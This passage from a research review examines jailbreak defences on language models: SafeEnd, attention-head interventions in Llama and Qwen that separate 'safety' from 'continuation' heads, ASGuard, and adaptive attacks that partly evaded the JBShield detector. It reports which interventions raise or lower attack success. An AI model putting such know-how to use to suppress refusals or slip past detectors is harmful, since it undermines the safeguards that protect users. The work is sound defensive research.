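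These models process text from left to right, so the exchange that SafeEnd places after the query can't change the vectors at the query's tokens. This is another difficulty for Chen and colleagues' description of SafeEnd as shifting the query's own representation back towards safety. The exchange can affect only later positions, including the one where the answer begins. The refusal in the exchange could act there through attention, either directly or by changing what the model looks up from the rest of the prompt.

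SafeEnd's success against Crescendo and X-teaming makes it more useful to developers but weaker as a test of the theory. Chen and colleagues derived SafeEnd from the idea that N harmful answers act like N training examples. Crescendo doesn't rely on a long list of such answers, yet SafeEnd stopped it completely. The effect of a late reminder to refuse would explain SafeEnd's success against all these attacks without reference to fine-tuning.

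### Heads that refuse and heads that continue

Another way to test a mechanism is to intervene on its components. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text it has already started. They proposed that some attention heads promote continuation and others promote refusal, and that the attack succeeds when the first group's effect outweighs the second's.

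To find the heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers copied one head's activations at a time from a successful attack into a run in which the model refused, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then switched off the most influential heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

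These names only describe the measured effects, so the next test is more informative. Deng and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the chosen heads by five, which they had not done when selecting them. In Llama, strengthening three safety heads reduced the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 58% to 16%, while strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 92%. Amplifying the two groups therefore changed the answer in opposite directions, as removing them had.

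The safety heads had different functions in Llama and Qwen. To separate recognising harm from refusing, Deng and colleagues required the models to answer harmful requests with an accepting word and harmless ones with a refusing word. Strengthening the heads in Llama raised the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 96.2%, and the share of harmless requests it mistook for harmful from 0.2% to 2.0%. In Qwen, the same change reduced correct answers on harmful requests from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused when it should have given the accepting word.

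They turned the finding into a defence that runs the model three times for each token: once normally, once with stronger safety heads and once with stronger continuation heads. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the last two runs to the normal scores. As a control, they did the same with random heads:

| | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, MaliciousInstruct | General knowledge | Following instructions |
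|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 26% | 58% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| Llama, random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Llama, chosen heads | 11% | 10% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| Qwen, unchanged | 36% | 68% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen, random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen, chosen heads | 9% | 7% | 71.8% | 61.6% |

The random heads had little effect on the attack, so the choice of heads matters. The defence made Qwen noticeably worse at following instructions, but using random heads instead produced about two thirds of that loss, which suggests that much of the loss came from the method of combining scores. Deng and colleagues then trained a copy of each model to imitate the defended one. The copy of Qwen resisted the attack slightly better, at 8% and 5%, and followed instructions almost as well as the original.

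This is better causal evidence than SafeEnd provides, but for a different attack. Deng and colleagues did not test many-shot jailbreaking or check whether their continuation heads look up earlier examples. A continuation head could be an induction head, or it could favour fluent text that follows from the last few words. Researchers could test this by measuring the heads' prefix-matching scores and then suppressing the heads during a many-shot attack. If retrieval explains the attack, suppressing the heads that retrieve from the demonstrations should flatten the slope. If only the intercept rose, the heads would affect the general tendency to comply rather than how the model uses the examples.

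Deng and colleagues mention another defence from 2026, ASGuard, which finds the attention heads involved in jailbreaks that change the tense of a request, rescales the heads' outputs and then fine-tunes the model. ASGuard also tests a mechanism by intervening on it, but only for this one kind of attack.

Defences based on internal mechanisms also need testing against attackers who know how they work. JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal vectors and then alters them to restore refusals. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), attacks designed to both suppress refusal and evade the detector partly succeeded, even with both stages of the defence active. An internal signal can therefore reliably identify known attacks even if other attacks can succeed without changing it.
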